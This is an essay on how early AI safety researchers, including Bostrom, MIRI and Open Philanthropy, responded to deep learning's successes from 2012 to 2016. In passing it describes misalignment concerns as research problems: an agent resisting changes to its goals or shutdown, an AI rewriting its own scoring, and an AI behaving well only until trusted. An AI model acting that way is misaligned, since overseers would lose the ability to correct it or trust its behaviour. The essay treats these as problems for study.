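# How the Early AI Safety Community Read the Deep Learning Breakthrough, 2012–2017

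## Deep learning's results from 2012 to 2015, and who was worried about advanced AI

Deep learning is a way of making AI programs by training them on examples instead of writing rules by hand. In 2012 a deep learning system won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2017 deep learning systems had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. A small community of researchers, writers and donors was already worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. They feared that such a system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and be too capable for anyone to stop. Many had formed their views before deep learning worked well, and people still argue about how quickly they saw what it meant for those views.

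### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results, and passes the total through a threshold or a simple curve before sending it on. In image recognition, the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the outputs are scores for the possible labels, such as "beagle" or "teapot". Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

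Training changes the weights. The programmer feeds in a labelled picture and measures how far the scores are from the right answer, which gives a single number, the error E. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, how much E would change if w changed a little. It starts at the output and moves back a layer at a time, since a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

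w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. After many passes through about a million labelled pictures, the network also does well on pictures outside the training set, without anyone having to describe what a beagle's ear looks like.

A network with only one layer of weights is limited in what it can compute, as a small example shows. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights a and b, and it switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. It should switch on only when exactly one input is 1, so a and b must each exceed t. It must also stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. But then a + b exceeds t too, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights fixes this, but an extra layer does. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second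 result from the first.

"Deep" means many such layers. In a network for images, the early layers typically come to respond to edges, later ones to textures and parts, and the last ones to whole objects. The idea was decades old by 2012. Large data sets and fast parallel hardware, above all graphics chips, made it practical.

### What changed between 2012 and 2015

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) includes a convenient list of the results. Holden Karnofsky ran a philanthropic project that was about to make AI risk a priority, so he had a reason to emphasize AI's successes. But the list is fairly disciplined. Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, based it on what had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers, and he left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's *Jeopardy!* win because they had not.

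The ImageNet contest asked programs to label photographs from a thousand categories. Its usual measure, top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which the right label is missing from the program's five best guesses. The best team's error was 28.2% in 2010, before entrants took up deep learning, and 3.6% in 2015. A trained human scored 5.1%. Most telling was the single year 2012, when a deep network cut the error by 9.4 percentage points, against a more typical yearly gain of about 3. That is roughly three years of progress at once, from a change of method. (The human comparison flatters the machine a little, since a good part of the difficulty for a person lies in remembering a thousand labels, many of them breeds of dog.)

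Speech recognition improved in much the same way. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, the older statistical models got about 24% of words wrong in 2011. Deep networks got about 16% wrong that same year and about 8% by 2015, so half of the total improvement came with the switch to deep networks. Late in 2015, Deep Speech 2 did better than trained humans on three of four transcription tasks from two other data sets.

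The Atari result is the odd one out, because nobody supplied right answers for the network to copy. The program received the pixels on the screen and the game score. For a given screen s and joystick move a, the network estimated Q(s, a), the total future score to expect after making that move. Training then pulled each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

that is, the points just won (r) plus the best estimate available from the next screen (s′), slightly discounted by the factor γ. By 2015 a system of this kind was playing many Atari games about as well as a human, as Karnofsky reported, without special tuning for each game. Each game still needed its own training run. What carried over was the method.

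Researchers were also trying deep learning on captioning pictures, translating phrases, generating images and answering questions. It seldom matched people at these. Karnofsky took the spread itself as a sign that the method might apply to many problems, and also conceded that researchers had found it hard to combine these networks with symbolic and logical reasoning. Both points seem right for the time. By the end of 2015 there was strong evidence that one approach could handle sight, sound and simple games, where the data were plentiful and the score was clear. There was much less evidence about reasoning or long-range planning. (AlphaGo's win over a top Go professional came in March 2016.)

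### The people who were worried

The oldest of the organisations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. Its best-known figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder and prolific essayist. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to lower the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". They took the idea from I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would find still further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky called the remedy "Friendly AI". The usual term now is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

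At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large questions about humanity's long-term prospects, AI among them.

MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford were both tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each at about $1 million a year, with MIRI's figure being its 2014 revenue of $1,237,557 and Oxford's being a 2013 budget. Not all of this money went to AI risk, because Bostrom's institute worked on threats to humanity in general. So did two newer groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute in Boston. Stanford had started a hundred-year study of AI's effects on society. For comparison, Karnofsky wrote that Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind and that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion.

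GiveWell evaluates charities. Its overview came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a venture to find other causes worth large grants. The project later separated from GiveWell as Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. In August 2015, the project was still undecided about AI. It called the document a "shallow overview" and got much of its technical advice from two young machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic) and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford.

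In that overview, GiveWell found that the field got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of this attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. MIRI's work leaned towards mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. So most of the people who had thought longest about AGI were outside machine learning when the ImageNet and speech results arrived.

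The gap began to narrow in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Future of Life Institute, which administered the grants, received over 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million in all. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for such research, as did the founders of DeepMind. But the letter was broad, and GiveWell could not tell how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth working on.

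### What they had said about neural networks before 2012

Bostrom had been hopeful about something quite like neural networks since the 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), written in 1997, he made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He began by estimating the brain's processing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5 × 10³ connections that carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second in total. Another estimate, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina, was 10¹⁴. If computers kept improving at their usual pace, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

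Bostrom doubted that entering facts by hand, as a team had done for over a decade with the CYC knowledge base, would produce the necessary software. He thought a machine that learned as a child does, from a rich stream of sights and sounds, was far more promising. The main risk was that the brain might depend on a huge amount of inborn, specialised wiring, which engineers would have to copy piece by piece. Bostrom thought this unlikely, and the evidence was good. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex seemed to be a fairly general learning device, perhaps with as few as two or three learning rules. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would know enough to imitate it in about fifteen years, by 2012.

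That prediction was at most half right. Bostrom was right to prefer learning over hand-coding, and right that weak hardware explained a lot of AI's earlier stagnation. But the 2012 breakthrough owed little to new neuroscience. It came from backpropagation, which Bostrom had judged biologically unrealistic and fit only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, since "it doesn't scale well". Bostrom also objected that backpropagation needs someone to supply the right answers, which seemed impractical outside narrow tasks, but ImageNet supplied millions of them. Bostrom wasn't confident about the date either. In a postscript of March 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50% and saw no major breakthrough yet.

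Yudkowsky started from a different picture of the mind. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem of interdependent internally specialized processes". That description doesn't rule out neural networks, but it fits poorly with the hope that one general learning method could produce most of a mind's abilities.

The scepticism is plainer in a December 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky recalled a layman asking whether his AI work used neural networks. He replied, "I think emphatically not." The layman protested that neural networks solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky saw this as the problem: "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good." A builder in that position could not predict that the AI would be safe,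 even if it ran.

The post supports a narrower version of the common claim that Yudkowsky bet against neural networks. It lists five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best available neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain, copying the brain part by part, and evolving an AI by simulated natural selection. Yudkowsky granted that copying the brain and simulating evolution would eventually work, given enough time and resources, but he did not grant this for running neural networks on a powerful computer. That omission was not a prediction of failure, but a reader in 2008 would hardly have expected the approach to succeed. He compared such efforts to those of medieval alchemists, who got nowhere until chemistry gave them insight into what they were doing.

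The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, replied that some systems may just be a mass of details, and that anyone counting on powerful insights should ask how often they turn up. Neither was describing deep learning, but Hanson's doubt has held up better than the alchemy comparison. The programs that won ImageNet worked well even though no one could yet explain in detail how they told one object from another.

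Yudkowsky (2008) raised a separate worry about safety in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He objected that neural networks are opaque and hard to make less so, and that their inventors had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He feared that the field would accumulate mature, powerful techniques that could together produce an unfriendly AI but were no use for building a friendly one, so he was not dismissing the techniques as weak. The record before 2012 therefore contains both low expectations of neural networks and a strong wish that AI would not come from them, and it is often hard to tell which of the two a writer was expressing.

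### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Taking deep learning seriously" could mean at least three things in these years:

- Deep learning's success shows that AGI is nearer than it had seemed.
- Deep learning plus a few more ideas will produce AGI.
- Safety research should assume that AGI will be built that way.

A researcher in 2015 could consistently believe that deep learning had brought AGI nearer and still prefer to fund general theory. She might have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, then moved to 30% after the ImageNet and Atari results, because machine perception now looked tractable and money and talent were pouring into the field. But she might also have thought that deep learning would fall well short of AGI, because planning and abstract reasoning would need several unknown ideas that looked nothing like a trained network. Since she expected the final design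 to be something else, she would rather fund general theory than spend ten years on the quirks of image classifiers.

Someone could also reasonably expect deep learning to provide most of what advanced AI requires and still work on general theory, believing that any powerful reasoner will raise the same problems. A researcher who doubted that deep learning would get that far could study it anyway, because trained networks exist and a laboratory can run experiments on them. In 2016, Karnofsky called it "a live possibility" that deep learning and perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for AI to transform the world.

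The claims also require different evidence. A shortened forecast is evidence that its author thought AGI was nearer, but not much evidence of how they expected it to be built. Only a statement about methods can show that. An organisation's research agenda and hiring are the main evidence of whether it planned its safety work around deep learning.

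## 2014–2015: Bostrom's Superintelligence and MIRI's first research agenda

Bostrom spent the first years of the deep learning boom writing *Superintelligence*. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom had planned to cover catastrophic risks in general, but AI, originally one chapter, became the subject of the whole book. It came out in 2014 and became a bestseller, with praise from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI a year later. In a review, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found it "markedly more up-to-date" than earlier writing on AI risk. But that literature was small, and the book's opening survey was somewhat out of date on machine learning.

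### Neural networks in chapter 1

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, introduced neural networks as part of AI's history. Along with genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by mutation and selection, they had revived AI in the 1990s after hand-written rules stalled. He gave them credit, noting that a network trained on sonar signals could tell submarines from mines and sea life more accurately than human experts, without anyone defining the categories first. But he did not mean "to elevate them above the many other techniques in machine learning".

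Bostrom's reason was mathematical. He saw neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and other methods that learn to classify from examples as approximations to one ideal, the perfect Bayesian agent. Training many kinds of neural network, for example, amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the weights that make the training examples as probable as possible. Each method has its own drawbacks in speed, memory use and transparency.

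That agent starts by giving every possible world a probability, with simpler worlds getting more. When it observes something, it sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and scales up the rest. If three worlds have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an observation rules out the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent then takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

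EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

Here U(w) is how much the agent values world w, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. No computer could do this calculation, because even a black-and-white screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is more than the number of computations anyone expects to ever take place in the observable universe. Bostrom therefore saw AI as a search for shortcuts that give up some optimality or generality but still perform well.

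The mathematics is fine, but treating every method as a shortcut to the same Bayesian ideal makes the importance of the 2012 breakthrough hard to see. On this view, a network that labels photographs better is just a better shortcut for photographs. Deep learning mattered because it kept improving as people added data and hardware, and comparing methods with the Bayesian ideal doesn't show which ones will do that. Bostrom did write, in parentheses, that machine learning had "benefited enormously" from faster computers and larger data sets.

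The chapter's main text doesn't mention the ImageNet result. It says object recognition had proved challenging, though there had been a fair amount of progress. Its example for speech recognition is hidden Markov models, an older statistical method that infers the sequence of speech sounds most likely to have produced a recording. Deep networks had already overtaken these models in 2011. The usual delay between writing and publishing a book surely explains some of this, since the newest entries in Bostrom's table of game-playing programs date from 2012.

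Two other remarks in the chapter look better now. Bostrom noted that chess had once seemed to require general intelligence, but a fairly simple algorithm turned out to be enough to play it well. He found it tempting to speculate that the same might be true of general reasoning. He also reported a common view that anyone who built a machine with an adult's command of language would either already have general AI or be very close to it. Neither remark mentions neural networks, but a reader who took both seriously would have been less surprised than most when a simple training method, applied to huge amounts of text, later produced the most general AI systems anyone had built.

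The forecasts show little sign of deep learning either. The best Go programs of 2012 played like very strong amateurs and were improving by about one dan, or grade, a year. Bostrom wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". AlphaGo did so much sooner. The earlier gains had come mostly from an older search method, and a change of method broke the trend, much as had happened on ImageNet in 2012.

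For AI in general, Bostrom relied on surveys of four groups of experts. They asked about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The combined median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom warned that the samples were small, and he thought a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. Two years after ImageNet, he therefore considered a long wait more likely than the experts did. His objection concerned the late dates, so it isn't evidence that he thought HLMI unlikely in the 2030s or 2040s.

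### The path Bostrom preferred and the path he expected

In September 2014, Bostrom described the possible routes to human-level AI in an article for The Conversation. One, which he called neuromorphic AI, was to borrow principles from the brain without copying its biological detail. He listed what people already knew about the brain: "it is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement learning", and it processes perception in a hierarchy. He suggested that only a few more principles might remain to be found. His list comes close to describing the Atari program from the previous year, although he named neither the program nor deep learning.

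A mathematical route to AI would work from first principles. A brute-force route would rely on computing power, for example by evolving programs on a huge scale. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer.

Among the ways of programming an AI, Bostrom preferred the mathematical one, because it would be more likely to force the programmers to understand what they were building. He compared it to working out the answers in an exam instead of copying a classmate's. Brain-inspired AI and brute force were both undesirable, he wrote, because they could succeed without that understanding, and massive hardware could partly substitute for insight. (Most attractive of all, perhaps, was to make humans smarter first, so that more competent people would oversee the transition.)

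But this was a preference, and in the same article for The Conversation he wrote that "we don't know which of them will get there first" and that he had no strong opinion about timing. He probably leaned towards the brain-inspired route, if any, because he expected work on brain emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before emulation itself succeeded. So people who remember Bostrom as predicting that mathematical AI would come first have confused his hopes with his expectations. The systems that arrived combined the two routes he had called undesirable. They are loosely brain-like networks trained with enormous computing power, and their builders do understand them poorly.

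Bostrom ended by recommending the problem of controlling superintelligence to "some of our generation's best mathematical talent". MIRI was already recruiting for it.

### What MIRI proposed to study

MIRI's first technical agenda circulated from late 2014. Its authors, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, argued that testing plus a gut feeling would never justify trusting a machine smarter than its makers. One would also need a formal account of what problem the machine was solving and why it should be expected to solve it. They picked six topics on which they thought mathematicians could make progress straight away:

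- World-models. Standard theories of learning place the agent outside the world, exchanging signals with it. A real machine is part of the world that it reasons about, and nobody had a formal account of learning from that position.
- Decision theory. Suppose an agent plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection, so both defect, although the two will always choose alike and would both do better by cooperating.
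- Logical uncertainty. A reasoner can know all the relevant facts and still lack the time to work out what follows from them.
- Reasoning about smarter successors. An agent that designs a cleverer agent can't predict its every move, or the successor wouldn't be cleverer. It needs general grounds for trust, and Gödel's theorems make these hard to come by for agents that rely on formal proof.
- Tolerance of error. By default, an agent has reason to stop people from changing its goals. A small version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but tries neither to cause nor to prevent the pressing.
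- Learning values. From examples of happy people labelled "good", a machine might learn to build animatronic dolls that imitate happiness.

The first four topics made up the largest part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design. Of these, logical uncertainty best shows what the work was like. Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the contraption is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Similarly, someone might know how to compute a distant digit of pi without knowing what the digit is.

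Nobody has computed the digit of pi in decimal place 10³⁰. Most people would give it a 1/10 chance of being a 7, which is sensible for betting, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1. The theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what they are already certain of, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. If the digit is in fact a 3, then "the digit is 7" contradicts the definition and must have probability 0. A reasoner who hasn't done the calculation can't tell whether 0 or 1 is right.

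The proposed fix lets the reasoner keep considering "impossible possibilities" until it finds the contradiction in them. It starts with ten possibilities, one for each digit, and gives each a probability of 1/10. If a quick argument then shows that the digit is odd, the reasoner rules out the five even digits, and the probability of 7 rises to 1/5. A full calculation would leave one digit with probability 1.

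Choosing the starting weights becomes difficult once the questions range over all of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein reported that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable set of weights, but that Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computer could even approximate them. Other proposals also fell short. This matters for safety because a machine reasons in this way whenever it considers what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do, so a flaw in this reasoning could affect almost every decision it makes.

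### Why theory first

*MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) gave the fullest explanation of how this work related to the networks that were winning contests. Soares wrote that researchers were advancing deep networks without a theory of why they worked so well or "a solid idea of what goes on beneath the hood". He accepted that this had produced useful applications and that others were working on the gaps in understanding, but he didn't think trial and error would be enough for a superintelligent machine.

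His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillating circuit. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would never have learned that such a solution was possible if they had tested their designs only in a simulation of the features they thought relevant.

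To choose problems, Soares asked what would remain unsolved even if the task were far simpler. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to answer questions about pictures. A sealed box shows the pictures and scores the answers. The computer can treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, throw out those that mispredict it, and give the answers that the remaining guesses score highest. It never has to look inside a guess, because all it needs is the predicted score. (The box must be indestructible, since otherwise the surest way to a high score may be to break it open and rewrite the scoring.)

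If the goal is instead to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, no box reports a score. The computer has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count those bonded to four others. But a program that predicts the camera feed may not contain anything labelled "carbon", and the count must still work after the discovery that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power, and Soares wanted MIRI to work on problems of this sort. In a footnote, he called deep learning "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people could already solve in principle by brute force. Those problems mattered for making AI more capable, but were a lower priority for making it safe.

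Soares also considered the obvious solution of having a person press a reward button whenever the machine seems to be doing well. He objected that correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system won't always mean maximising a signal that a less intelligent supervisor controls. AI companies later adopted a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which now underlies every major language model. Ough credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at Bostrom's institute, with helping to create it. The method made the models far more useful, but it doesn't answer Soares's objection, which was about systems much smarter than their supervisors.

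Soares's historical argument seems weaker. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. A practical champion followed 46 years later, using tree search. Chess engineers thus built on existing theory, whereas deep learning systems worked before researchers could fully explain them. Soares knew this and worried because of it, but it also meant that engineers might never need the theory MIRI hoped to give them.

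### Was the agenda a bet against deep learning?

Soares wrote that MIRI did not discriminate between types of AI software, and that solutions to its problems should help "regardless of their architecture". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page for the agenda under its later title, justifies general theory on the grounds that little was known about how such systems would work.

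The technical text mostly supports this. In the section on value learning, Soares and Fallenstein compared the problem to image recognition. They noted that nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples, and perhaps a system could learn human values in a similar way. They would probably not have chosen this comparison if they had dismissed machine learning. They also granted that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence, but claimed that such systems were unlikely to be aligned.

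MIRI was betting that a theory of ideal reasoning would carry over to whatever machine people ended up building, and that there would be time to develop it, rather than betting on deep learning's limits. Soares expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety and transparency, a requirement that a single large trained network doesn't obviously meet. Soares and Fallenstein had a long time frame in mind, imagining the "chagrin" of needing a mature theory "in a few decades" and not having one. They gave a short section to the possibility that the work would prove irrelevant, which they called a hazard of any work done in advance.

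The wording softened a little in revision. The first version says that in safety-critical applications "it is crucial that the theory come first". The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), asks only for "certain theoretical insights" to come first. The six topics stayed the same. Of the three claims about deep learning set out earlier, MIRI plainly rejected the one about planning safety research around it (at least until a second agenda in 2016) and left the other two open. Its team, which had three researchers by Soares's count, could not have covered everything anyway.

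### Jacob Cannell's objection

One member of the community, Jacob Cannell, argued in 2015 that deep learning was the path to AGI. He wrote on LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) told the forum's readers that they were wrong to see the mind as a collection of specialised modules shaped by evolution. He thought the brain was mostly one general learning system. In his view, evolution supplied the learning machinery, a rough layout and some simple circuits, and experience supplied nearly everything else.

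The evidence included the rewired ferrets that Bostrom had found persuasive in the 1990s. Cannell added blind people who learn to navigate by echoes, which they process in what would normally be visual cortex. Cannell also cited deep learning, in which simple learning rules on fast hardware had become the leading approach to vision, speech and Atari, and called it "a path (and perhaps the only viable path) to AGI".

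To estimate the timing roughly, Cannell compared the brain's 100 billion or so neurons and 100 trillion or so connections with the largest network a single graphics chip could already train, which had about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. Both counts differed by a factor of 10,000, a gap that suggested a large organisation might soon close it. Cannell wrote that AGI of this kind "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly". If training data shapes the mind, safety should come from controlling the training, so Cannell proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds without letting them know the worlds were simulated.

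The first critical commenter under Cannell's post made good points. Brain regions specialise in the same way from person to person, and damage to one can cause a very specific disability, such as face blindness. Deep networks also needed far more examples than people do: all of ImageNet, millions of sentence pairs for translation, days of continuous play for Atari. Cannell replied that damaging hardware also damages whatever learned software runs on it, so evidence from injuries can't distinguish between the two theories. His reply seems right, but the point about data was stronger, and networks and people still differ in this way. That difference didn't matter much for capability, because developers could supply more data.

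A few weeks later, Cannell made the argument directly to MIRI in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*. He wrote that the search for guarantees belonged to an older computer science that looked for exact solutions, while modern machine learning relied on approximations judged by experiment. He argued that if the brain is efficient, AGI will probably resemble it, so a theory of safe AGI should cover artificial brains. He suggested testing safety on a population of childlike AGIs and breeding from the safest.

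Another commenter replied that one would need a reason to think that safety shown in a weak system would last as the system gained resources, and Soares agreed. The machine learning researcher David Krueger added that people understood the training methods well enough, but not the networks they produced. An AI might also behave well just long enough to win people's trust. These replies seem to me the best part of MIRI's case, and they don't depend on decision theory or logical uncertainty.

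Some of the doubts came from people who were not neural network enthusiasts. Kaj Sotala suspected that assuming unlimited computing power had led MIRI to the wrong question about world-models. He thought a machine with limited resources would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and that machine learning experiments seemed the best way to find out how. Jacob Steinhardt, who was then advising GiveWell on AI, replied "+1" in agreement.

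Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter wrote that they knew of nobody who sincerely believed that self-improving superintelligence built from deep neural networks was imminent. Cannell was at least close to believing it. In 2025, someone called the comment "deeply ironic".

In his reply to Cannell, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set the system up and run it on lots of data, and then give a guided tour of the machine discovering general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell expected the programmer to shrug and say that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell instead expected the programmer to use brain-like networks and have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". Today's programmers can set up the network and run it on lots of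 data, but they can explain only parts of how it works.

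## 2016: Open Philanthropy's forecast and MIRI's machine learning agenda

In May 2016, MIRI and Open Philanthropy each announced how deep learning had changed their plans. On 4 May, MIRI said that half its team would spend most of the coming year on AI systems resembling those already in use. On 6 May, Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky forecast that AI might transform the world within twenty years. The two decisions weren't fully independent. Karnofsky had relied heavily on Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, and MIRI thanked the same three for discussing its new programme.

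### Karnofsky's forecast

The forecast was about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted a looser term than AGI, because an AI might speed up science enormously and still lack many human abilities. He also gave a definition that was easier to check, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first was to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change. The second was to do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned most of its wages in 2016, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people. The third was for an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the change directly.

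Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would agree, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same period. In a companion post for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project, he wrote that transformative AI was also quite plausibly more than a century away. He needed only a modest probability, because twenty years is a short time for a funder trying to build up a research field.

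He started with expert surveys but learned little from them. In the survey he trusted most, researchers' median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024, and the mean was 2034, but he thought most respondents had answered without much thought.

He put more weight on how many ideas were still missing. Each intellectual task might need its own kind of algorithm, so that a machine scientist would need one method for reading papers, another for choosing questions and another for designing experiments. Progress would then take a very large number of specialised insights. Alternatively, the brain might reuse a few methods, in which case a few general insights could bring rapid progress almost everywhere. Yudkowsky and Cannell had disagreed about the mind in much the same way. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience was compatible with both possibilities. Most of AI's history looked like the first, but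 deep learning's spread was some evidence for the second.

His three advisers then spent several months drawing up a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Three other early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. It was not clear that the list was long. Several problems might share a solution, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error or more study of the brain. Karnofsky named one possible obstacle, unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data). If that turned out to be very hard, progress might slow dramatically.

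The group collectively saw at least a 10% chance within twenty years, and Karnofsky took his number from that estimate. The list was also consistent with his view that one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning might be enough.

Deep learning also changed his mind about what kind of AI to worry about. In 2012, he had criticised MIRI for assuming that advanced AI would act as an "agent" pursuing goals, when people might build a "tool" whose workings they could inspect. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that reinforcement learning, the reward-driven training behind the Atari program, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep networks also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. (The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had moved him more, because he had expected machine learning researchers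 to produce strong counterarguments and they didn't.)

Karnofsky had also believed that AI methods would change so much that safety work on current ones would be wasted. He withdrew that argument in the companion post, partly because it is weaker if transformative AI may be only twenty years away. Of the three claims about deep learning, he accepted that it had brought advanced AI nearer, took seriously the possibility that it might supply most of what advanced AI needed, and thought some safety research should build on it.

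### How well supported was it?

Karnofsky admitted that the advisers were his friends, were junior, and did not represent the field. The list of problems was unpublished, and the estimate rested on many conversations that nobody had written up. He did not expect outsiders to find the post very convincing, and they had good reason not to, since they couldn't check its most important step. One would also expect young deep learning researchers to be optimistic about deep learning. Still, few people were better placed to know what it could do. Karnofsky said he would have given a much lower figure if their list had been longer and more varied.

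One reason for doubt was that AI researchers had been wrong before. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, studied past forecasts and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 (Muehlhauser 2016). I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994. Many researchers were cautious even near the end of this period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. After 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs with narrow commercial uses.

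Karnofsky concluded from this that researchers had raised one serious false alarm, not a long series, and granted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed it. This concession seems more damaging than he acknowledged. One failure is a small sample, but it came from the main earlier period in which leading researchers thought human-level AI was a few decades away.

Robin Hanson objected to the idea that only a few insights were missing. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, he thought the brain contained many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task might use several of them. Improving one module would therefore do little for the whole. Economies, ecosystems and large pieces of software also tend to improve through many small changes. Google's software gave it a big advantage in its own industry,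 but not in every other one. Hanson was mainly arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which one AI outstrips everyone else in days or weeks, but the argument also applies to Karnofsky's slower scenario.

Open Philanthropy answered that a few insights might produce a system that *learns* to do many things. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expected, because the complexity would come from training. Modern language models fit this description well, since their training procedure takes far less space to write down than the billions of learned weights that result. Hanson may still be right about the brain, but that doesn't mean engineers have to design each module themselves.

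### MIRI's second research programme

MIRI's existing agenda was not based on any view about when AGI would arrive or whether it would resemble current machine learning. Jessica Taylor led the new programme, with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, to study what would follow if techniques like the current ones produced AGI. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said the work assumed that future systems would still rely on "something like deep learning" and that AGI might come within a couple of decades. She wasn't confident of either assumption, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

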